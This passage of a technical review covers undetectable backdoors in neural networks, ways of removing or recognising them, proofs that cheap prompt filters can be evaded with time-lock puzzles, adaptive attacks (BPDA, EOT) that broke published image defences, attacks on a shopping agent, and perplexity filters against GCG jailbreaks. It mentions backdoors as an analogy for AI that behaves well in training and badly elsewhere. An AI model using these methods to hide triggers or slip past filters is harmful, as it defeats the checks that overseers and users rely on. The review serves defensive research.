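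The second construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. An honest trainer draws the first layer's weights at random from a bell curve and trains only the output layer. The dishonest company draws the first layer's weights from a distribution that looks the same but has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer.

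Telling the tampered random numbers from honest ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Assuming those problems are hard, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company followed the agreed training procedure and tampered only with the random numbers, so an audit of the rest would find nothing wrong. The attack's one weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change that triggers the backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the key.

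This result also limits what efficient verifiers can certify. Suppose an efficient verifier that never issues false certificates could certify honest networks of this kind at a radius larger than the change needed to trigger the backdoor. It would never certify a backdoored network at that radius, so it could efficiently distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones, which the theorem rules out. The proof does not cover networks produced by certified training, because that is a different procedure.

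Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change its weights. A customer would probably notice, though, that training had no effect.

Later papers describe how far the theory extends to larger networks:

- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof for visible weights needs a single layer and a known random distribution. An extension to arbitrary networks and language models uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This is still impractical.
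- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in modern networks that defences based on inspecting the weights failed to stop. That no efficient test can find them is still a conjecture, because a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.
- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses.

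### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to defend against backdoors without first checking for them. The method comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers modulo $n$ gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are correct more than half the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of $u$ and take the most common result.

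A model with a backdoor is right on most inputs and wrong on a few. Suppose the true labels are close to a linear function of $n$ input values, and the defender wants a trustworthy label for an input $x^*$. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, asks the model for their labels, and extrapolates linearly from those labels to estimate the label at $x^*$. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point, considered alone, is a typical random input on which the model is probably accurate, so a wrong answer planted at $x^*$ has almost no influence.

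The number of queries does not grow with $n$, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch takes examples at least in proportion to $n$. However, small errors at the two points grow by a factor of about $n$ at $x^*$. A version for polynomials uses more points on the line, and its errors grow much faster.

The 2022 paper suggested randomized smoothing as a partial remedy, but it is a poor defence against backdoors. Smoothing queries the model only near the input $x^*$, and an attacker who built the model can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. An attacker who knows the noise level can also design a backdoor that uses a larger change to the input than smoothing covers.

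The line method's only assumption about the attack is that it leaves the model accurate on average, which the defender can test. But the method assumes a lot about the task, including that inputs are evenly spread over a known region and that the true labels nearly follow a simple formula. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender who can only query the model must make some assumption of this kind. If labels had no structure, the defender could learn nothing about $x^*$ from the model's answers at other points, and removing a backdoor would take about as much data as training a new model. Nobody has shown that photographs or language have the structure these methods need.

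### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The undetectability theorems apply to a defender who has to judge a model before seeing any suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, instead ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when someone uses it. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a known class of functions.
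2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it freely could make the honest and backdoored cases look alike.

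If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender labels small random samples with the suspect function, learns a new function from each, and lets the new functions vote on the input. A small sample probably misses the inputs whose labels the attacker changed, so the vote matches $f$'s output. With a VC dimension of 1,000, this works well if the backdoor affects one input in a million, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee if it affects one in a hundred.

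This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all moderately sized circuits has no efficient defence. The attacker changes the program's output at the trigger $x^*$ and then obfuscates the program. Even with both the program and the trigger, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the program has been changed.

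Decision trees are much easier to defend when all inputs are equally likely. A tree asks yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a leaf, and a leaf reached after 20 questions handles about one input in a million. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as the trigger. Since they can disagree on only very few inputs, at least one of those leaves must be deep. The deep leaf is probably in the backdoored tree, because a random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in an honest tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore reject inputs that reach unusually deep leaves, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

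Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. They warn that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing would make such a system's trigger random. But a developer would have records of the training, which the defender in their game does not.

### Prompts that a cheap filter cannot recognise

Many developers screen prompts with a filter that is much smaller than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that such a filter cannot protect every possible model. The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its weights, that innocent prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist.

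A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. The best-known kind asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else is believed to need $t$ squarings, one after another, and extra processors do not help.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted request looks like random bits, so the attacker can feed it to a program that uses random bits to choose the words of innocent prompts. The resulting prompt looks innocent to any filter that has too little time to solve the puzzle. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

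An ordinary chatbot does not do this. Ball and colleagues built the model for their proof, and they acknowledge that it may seem contrived. They also prove stronger versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret, or the model has a public encryption key. In those cases, even a filter that runs longer than the model fails. These versions fit a model with a planted backdoor better than a model from an honest developer.

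Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful answers look the same as harmless ones to every efficient filter that checks a model's answers. Their proof constructs its own standard of harm, and they note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a filter that searched responses for known secret values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. Such a filter requires the defender to know exactly what to look for, and a search for exact text could miss a secret that the model had encoded.

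Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but the theorems show only that filters fail for some models. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that are as powerful as the model or that read its internal activity. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be trustworthy, and that developers might then use it in place of the model. This objection is serious if the filter has to be a general-purpose system, but a model trained only to judge requests has a narrower task and might be easier to check.

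### Worst cases and limits on what a system can do

The theorems on undetectable backdoors and prompt filtering show that a sufficiently skilled attacker can defeat a defence. They do not establish how many real attackers have that skill, and a filter that fails in the worst case may still stop most attacks in practice. But a contrived proof can lead to a practical attack. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), which builds on Ball and colleagues' theorem, reports getting past prompt filters in deployed products.

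All these results concern distinguishing harmful inputs, models or answers from harmless ones. A defence that limits what a system can do does not have to make that distinction. If an e-mail assistant cannot send messages to new addresses, a hidden instruction cannot make it send a user's files to a stranger, even if a filter misses the instruction. A bank can require a person to approve every large loan, which limits the damage from a backdoored classifier. Such limits make the system less useful, and an attacker can still misuse its remaining abilities.

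## Independent attacks on image defences

Since 2017, researchers have attacked one another's defences for image classifiers, producing evidence of how often published defences fail. Theorems about detection and filtering do not show how often this happens.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples, and then MagNet, a defence built from autoencoders. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Outsiders still kept finding much stronger attacks than the designers had.

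### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They left out those with proofs and one with only a black-box claim, and attacked the other nine. Because they did not pick the defences that looked weakest, their results are better evidence of a general failure rate than those of most attack papers.

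Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The table shows accuracy under attack for each defence used alone.

| Defence | What it does | Images | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
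| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
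| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55 |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

For most of these defences, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8/255. The limit was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. For input transformations and Defense-GAN, the limit was a small $L_2$ distance.

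Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy under attack is partly due to errors in its search for the generator output closest to each image. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The actual search altered many of them enough to make the attack fail.

### Steps that have no useful gradient

Software finds a gradient by running the network forwards and then working backwards, multiplying by the slope of each step. JPEG compression includes a rounding step, like the one in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER. The slope of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is too.

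Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence applies a clean-up step $g$ before the classifier $f$. A clean-up step has to leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the slope of $x$ with respect to itself is 1. The attacker runs the real $g$ forwards but treats its slope as 1 on the way back:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

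If a defence rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, the classifier receives a pixel of 0.63 as 0.6, and small changes to the pixel make no difference. BPDA therefore uses the classifier's slope at 0.6. If that slope favours a brighter pixel, the attacker keeps raising the value, and once it passes 0.65 the classifier receives 0.7. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps.

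Some steps do not resemble the identity function. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp, again only in the backward pass. Using an approximation in the forward pass as well was much less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend, because the attack then targeted a different system.

BPDA with the identity function was enough to defeat JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction. The designers of the input transformations had reported more than 60% accuracy for their best versions under the strongest attack they tested. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero and could make the classifier give any wrong label they chose.

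### Averaging over a defence's randomness

A randomized defence does have gradients, but each random draw gives a different one. An attacker who follows the gradient for one draw finds a change that works for that draw and may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

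The attacker takes $n$ draws of the defence's randomness, averages their gradients, makes one small change to the image and repeats. This requires knowing the distribution but not the draw that the defender will use. A fresh, secret draw therefore gives little protection if one altered image can fool the classifier under nearly every draw. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because its certificate already applies to the vote over the whole distribution.

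The designers of random resizing had tested an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with EOT, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. The designers of activation pruning had tested only an attack that takes a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step was enough to defeat that defence.

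Backpropagating through a long computation can make gradients vanish or explode, which is a different difficulty for attackers. PixelDefend uses such a computation, and its designers thought this made an attack on the whole system impractical. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through it, and cut PixelDefend's accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

### Why adversarial training held up

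Adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to do well on the worst change it can find to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

Adversarial training's inner maximum cannot be computed exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. Athalye and colleagues attacked networks trained this way and could not refute the designers' claims. They also could not refute the claims for cascade adversarial training, but its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70%.

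The most successful of the nine defences was not attack-agnostic, because its designers fixed a threat model and generated attacks within it throughout training. However, training against $L_\infty$ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

Combining thermometer encoding with another defence could even do harm. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy with adversarial training added, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The training had used an attack that did not work properly on the encoding, so the network never learned to resist an effective one.

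Adversarial training is still the standard comparison. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% to 71.1% for the leading RobustBench model. Adversarial training on a small network without extra data still gives only 47% to 49% under AutoAttack, as measured in *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026).

### Thirteen defences that designers had tested adaptively

By 2020 designers knew about BPDA and EOT, and most used them to test their defences. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened every one without needing new techniques. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't estimate how many defences fail in general. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, while those of the thirteenth did not reply.

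| Defence | Accuracy in earlier tests (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50 | 32 |
| ME-Net, ordinary training | 35 | 15 |
| Mixup Inference | about 57 | 43.9 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 55 | 37 |

All these figures are for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Mixup Inference averages the classifier's predictions over mixtures of the input with other images. Its base network reached 42.5% accuracy without the mixing, so the defence added almost nothing.

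### k-Winners-Take-All

This defence sets out to destroy gradients. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and replaces the rest with zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the $k$ largest, which makes the network's output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the output near a test image and found flat stretches separated by jumps. The gradient describes only the current stretch, so it gives no information about the output after the next jump.

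The designers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried attacks made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box test. Such transferred attacks are often weak, because networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally. The designers had not tried attacks that need no gradients and instead search by querying the defended model for its scores or labels.

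Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD against k-Winners-Take-All for 400 steps, but it found adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random changes, with a typical size of 8/255 per pixel value. This works for the same reason that comparing points several steps apart on a staircase shows which way is down, even though each step is flat. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version of the defence and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all the protection that adversarial training gives, as thermometer encoding had.

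### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes a random selection of pixels and fills the gaps using matrix completion. Attacks had already broken similar defences, and ME-Net's designers tested theirs much more thoroughly. They used BPDA to attack through the reconstruction step, ran black-box attacks and designed two adaptive attacks of their own.

The designers' mistake was to use the gradient for only one random set of deleted pixels at each step of their attack. They restarted the attack several times, but each restart repeated the same noisy search from another point. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients for 40 random sets at each step, the adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. The designers should have doubted their own adaptive attacks, which had done worse than plain PGD with BPDA.

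Training on incomplete images apparently made ME-Net's network a little more robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction and attacked the ordinarily trained classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. They also found that the reconstruction hardly changed these small images, so most of the apparent protection came from the random deletion.

### Attacks that aim at the wrong thing

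Other designers chose an objective that did not measure success. In asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector, the highest score decides the label, and the system rejects an image if even that score is low. Its designers tried to maximize

$$\max_{i \ne y} h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. But an attack can raise every detector's score by the same amount, which increases this quantity and leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time and measured its lead over the others. They had expected this defence to resist them, because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

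The Odds are Odd detects attacks by adding noise to an image and checking whether the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector relied on a trait of standard attacks, which are easy to catch because the classifier labels their images with unusually high or low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made images whose scores matched those of a genuine image from another class and stayed stable under noise. The detector caught none of these images, and the classifier mislabelled all of them.

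Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defences that the team broke completely, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors. They caution that their results concern particular defences and how their designers tested them, and that some of the underlying ideas may still be useful.

### Diffusion purification after DiffPure

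DiffPure, a diffusion purifier published in 2022, revived the idea behind PixelDefend with a much better image generator. It has no certificate, but it is hard to attack because it uses randomness and because working backwards through its long chain of calculations takes a great deal of memory.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites several later attacks that reduced the robustness first reported for purifiers of this kind, and one analysis that attributes most of that robustness to randomness. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports results on ImageNet for perturbations of up to 4/255. With DiffPure, a standard classifier had 68% accuracy on clean images and 65% under a PGD attack that ignored the purifier. When the attack averaged gradients over DiffPure's randomness, accuracy fell to 36%. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to zero on all four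 classifiers tested.

The 36% is probably too high. Guesmi and Shafique's full attack combined averaging with BPDA, but it needed too much memory to run on DiffPure. AutoAttack left 41%, more than plain PGD did, although AutoAttack should normally be at least as strong. They also had a rival defence to promote, though that gave them a reason to attack DiffPure harder.

### Screenshots read by web agents

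Lin and colleagues studied an AI agent that shops online, rather than a classifier. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, is asked to pick a particular product from a web page showing five. The attacker controls the photograph of a wrong product and alters it to make the agent pick that product. Each pixel value may change by up to 64/255. The changes are visible, but two people could still identify the products.

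The table shows how often the agent chose correctly. The first attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence, and prepared the photographs to withstand the compression and resizing that websites apply. The second optimized the attack through the defence.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it (%) | Adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
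| DiffCAP, a purifier that decides when to stop adding noise | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| SSNI, a purifier that estimates the noise each image needs | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| Diffusion purification at a fixed noise level | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, a purifier with extra noise in selected areas | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer with more noise elsewhere | 89.2 | 80.8 |

These tests used 60 pages, or 20 for DiffCAP and SSNI, so the figures are rough. The 95% interval is 2% to 17% for JPEG and 38% to 63% for purification at a fixed level. The fall in JPEG's accuracy is far too large to be chance, and it agrees with earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite. In that work, JPEG cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimizing through the compression raised it to 53.3%.

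Diffusion purification did much better than JPEG, but Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive-attack figures as upper bounds. Their attack averaged two noise draws per step, compared with 40 in the attack on ME-Net. The 80.8% in the last row warrants particular caution because it comes from Lin and colleagues' own variant, which nobody else had attacked.

A static attack that covered more JPEG quality settings was enough to weaken JPEG compression as a defence for photographs containing text. Compression at quality 20 kept 71% accuracy against changes prepared for settings from 60 to 95. When Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for settings down to 10, accuracy fell to 59%. Part of the original robustness came from using a setting that the attacker had not prepared for.

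Estimating the attack from the image did not help either. SSNI is meant to add more noise when an image looks attacked, but its estimate barely changed when the attack was a smooth, visible change that resembled ordinary content. Against the unaware attacker, SSNI kept 57%, while a fixed noise level with the same accuracy on clean pages kept 75%.

### Defences that distort a model's scores

Some designers protect only against black-box attackers, who send many queries and use the returned scores to guide their search. Such an attacker watches the margin between the top class and the runner-up, and keeps any change that reduces it. A defence called AAA, from 2022, reports a false margin while leaving the label alone. In its simplest version, a true margin $L$ becomes

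$$2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L,$$

where $\tau$ sets the length of each interval. With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. The attacker has made progress, but it looks like a setback.

An attacker who knows this can prefer larger margins. A second version of AAA was designed to address that problem, with a reported margin that rises in some places and falls in others. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) attacked both versions with a search that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck. On one ImageNet classifier, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 17.5% with the first version and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the second. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also attacked the second version and succeeded on 41% of images.

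### New defences tested only by their designers

Both groups that attacked AAA proposed replacements. The results for these come from the designers' own tests, as did the results for the thirteen defences before Tramèr and colleagues attacked them.

Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense cuts the reported margin into many short pieces, so that neither direction of search is reliable. Under the most effective of four search tactics, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, three defended classifiers kept 61% to 81% accuracy. But that tactic barely worked on undefended classifiers either, leaving them at 58% to 78%, so these results can't show that the defence is strong.

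A more basic weakness of the formula is that its two branches produce reported margins in separate ranges. With Fu and colleagues' settings, the first interval gives values up to 1.8 on one branch and from 1.8 to 6 on the other. An attacker who knows the settings can therefore tell which branch produced a value and calculate the true margin, which none of the four tactics does.

Javeri and colleagues' defence uses false scores chosen to misdirect the attacker's search. In their adaptive tests the attack succeeded on 30% of images, compared with 34% for their ordinary $L_\infty$ attack on the same classifier. The adaptive attacks therefore seem to have been no stronger, assuming they used the same limit on changes to the image.

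DRIFT, the defence by Guesmi and Shafique, works in the white-box setting by passing images through small filters trained so that their gradients point in different directions. It kept 48% to 55% accuracy on four ImageNet classifiers under the strongest attack they tried on each. They also checked that DRIFT's gradients match the real local slopes, which rules out the simplest kind of gradient masking. However, their theorem covers only changes designed against a single filter, and an adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools all of them. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy on one classifier was 54% with the full method but 4% without the training terms that separate the gradients. DRIFT's robustness therefore depends almost entirely on attackers being unable to combine the gradients.

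Ye and colleagues make the boldest claim, for a defence called DIGN. It takes an adversarially trained network, adds small trainable components, puts random noise on every input and smooths the result with a filter. They report 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, up from 47.0% for the original network. This is five points above the leading RobustBench model, even though DIGN's network has only 6 million parameters and uses no extra data. Accuracy was almost the same, 75.7%, under an attack that used only the model's scores, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

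Other results in the paper suggest that the attacks were too weak. An $L_2$ attack of length 0.5 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, although the same attack cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 82% to 58%. Without the filter, accuracy kept falling as the attack averaged more noise draws, from 74.9% with 5 draws to 68.7% with 30.

Ye and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate how many draws an attacker might need. Let $\mu$ be the true average gradient and $V$ the variance of the gradients. The average of $K$ draws has an expected squared error of $V/K$. In the version without the filter, gradients for different noise draws were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.001. If they have similar lengths, $V$ is about 1,000 times $\|\mu\|^2$, so an attacker would need roughly 1,000 draws per step for the average to contain as much signal as noise. The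 comparison stopped at 30 draws, whereas the attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All used 20,000 samples per step.

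## Tests of perplexity filters and randomized prompts

The first attack-agnostic defences for chatbots borrowed two ideas from image classification: detecting unusual inputs and voting over altered copies of an input. They appeared in 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for jailbreaks. GCG appends a string to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to pick tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) that make a refusal less likely. The string usually looks like gibberish, and changing a few of its characters often stops it from working.

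A perplexity filter rejects text that looks like gibberish. Randomized-prompt defences change characters in the prompt at random to try to break an adversarial string. Both depend on side effects of GCG's search that other jailbreaks may not have.

### How a perplexity filter scores text

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each token. For a text of $t$ tokens,

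$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A model that gave every token a probability of one in 20 would produce a perplexity of 20.

Suppose a harmful request of 30 ordinary tokens, each with a log-probability of −3, is followed by 20 odd tokens at −8 each. The average log-probability is −5, so the perplexity is $e^5 \approx 148$, compared with $e^3 \approx 20$ for the request alone. If the attacker adds another 200 ordinary tokens, the average rises to −3.4 and the perplexity falls to about 30. A filter that averages over the whole prompt can then hardly detect the odd tokens.

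A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches of the prompt and uses the highest value. A window that covers only the unusual tokens still has a perplexity of $e^8 \approx 2{,}980$, however much ordinary text surrounds them.

### The first tests and their false alarms

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one on five small chatbots. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unmodified harmful request in their test set, so the filter reacted only to what GCG had added. Without a filter, GCG's success rate ranged from 4% to 96% across the chatbots. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts, and a filter with a ten-token window caught all of them.

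The plain filter also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which chatbot supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered dropping about one in ten harmless prompts untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, even the 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

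*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short prompts and those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

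GCG prompts are long because of the added string, whereas many of the strange but harmless prompts were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and had far fewer false alarms than a simple threshold. But it missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

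*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless listed a low false-positive rate as an advantage of perplexity filters, on the grounds that legitimate inputs are rarely improbable. This holds for standard English instructions, but much less for the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas found difficult.

### Searches that include the filter

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter. They added perplexity to the quantity that GCG tries to reduce:

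$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{PPL}}.$$

The first term falls as the chatbot becomes more likely to comply, and the second falls as the added string becomes more probable. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the attack almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. Larger values of $\lambda$ made the attack useless. Satisfying two goals at once is harder for GCG than for an image attacker, because GCG has to replace whole tokens, while an image attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values slightly.

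The length of the string mattered a great deal:

| Length of added string | Attack success without the filter (%) | Prompts that passed the windowed filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |

If an attack's chance of success is independent of its chance of passing the filter, about 17% of the ten-token attacks do both, compared with 5% of the 20-token ones. Shortening the string may therefore have tripled the attack's success rate against the filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter withstood the text optimizers available in 2023 and left open whether better ones would defeat it.

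Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposed a common limit for comparing attacks. Different language models assign different perplexities to the same text, so a threshold for one model means little for another, and it's hard to tell why a text scored badly. They replaced the language model with counts of how often one token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens. Apart from an adjustment for pairs that never occur, the probability of a token is

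$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}, x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})}.$$

If "of" occurs 1,000 times and "the" follows it 250 times, "the" has a probability of 0.25 after "of". Anyone can look up which word pairs gave a prompt a high score.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five published attacks to stay under the same limit on this score. They also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, since an attack can look better just because it ran longer. Success rates against recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but attacks that search token by token, as GCG does, still clearly outperformed those in which a language model writes the prompt. The successful prompts relied on rare pairs, including some typical of code or Reddit.

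This result weakens the hope that token-by-token search fails under a fluency limit. However, a limit on pairs is easier to satisfy than one based on a modern language model. A table of pair counts would not flag a nonsensical sentence made entirely of common pairs, but a language model would.

### Jailbreaks that are fluent to begin with

An attacker can also avoid producing gibberish. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms. It chooses the replacements that bring the chatbot's internal representation of the request closest to that of harmless requests, while a second model checks that the meaning has stayed the same. The attack requires white-box access to the chatbot.

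To test it, they built a stronger filter than the earlier ones and set its threshold so that it flagged only 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The filter moves a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time, whereas Jain and colleagues had cut the prompt into separate chunks. The table shows the percentage of 159 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after filtering, for three of the 13 chatbots.

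| Attack | Llama 2 7B, before | After | Vicuna 13B, before | After | Qwen 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| GCG | 32.7 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.0 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
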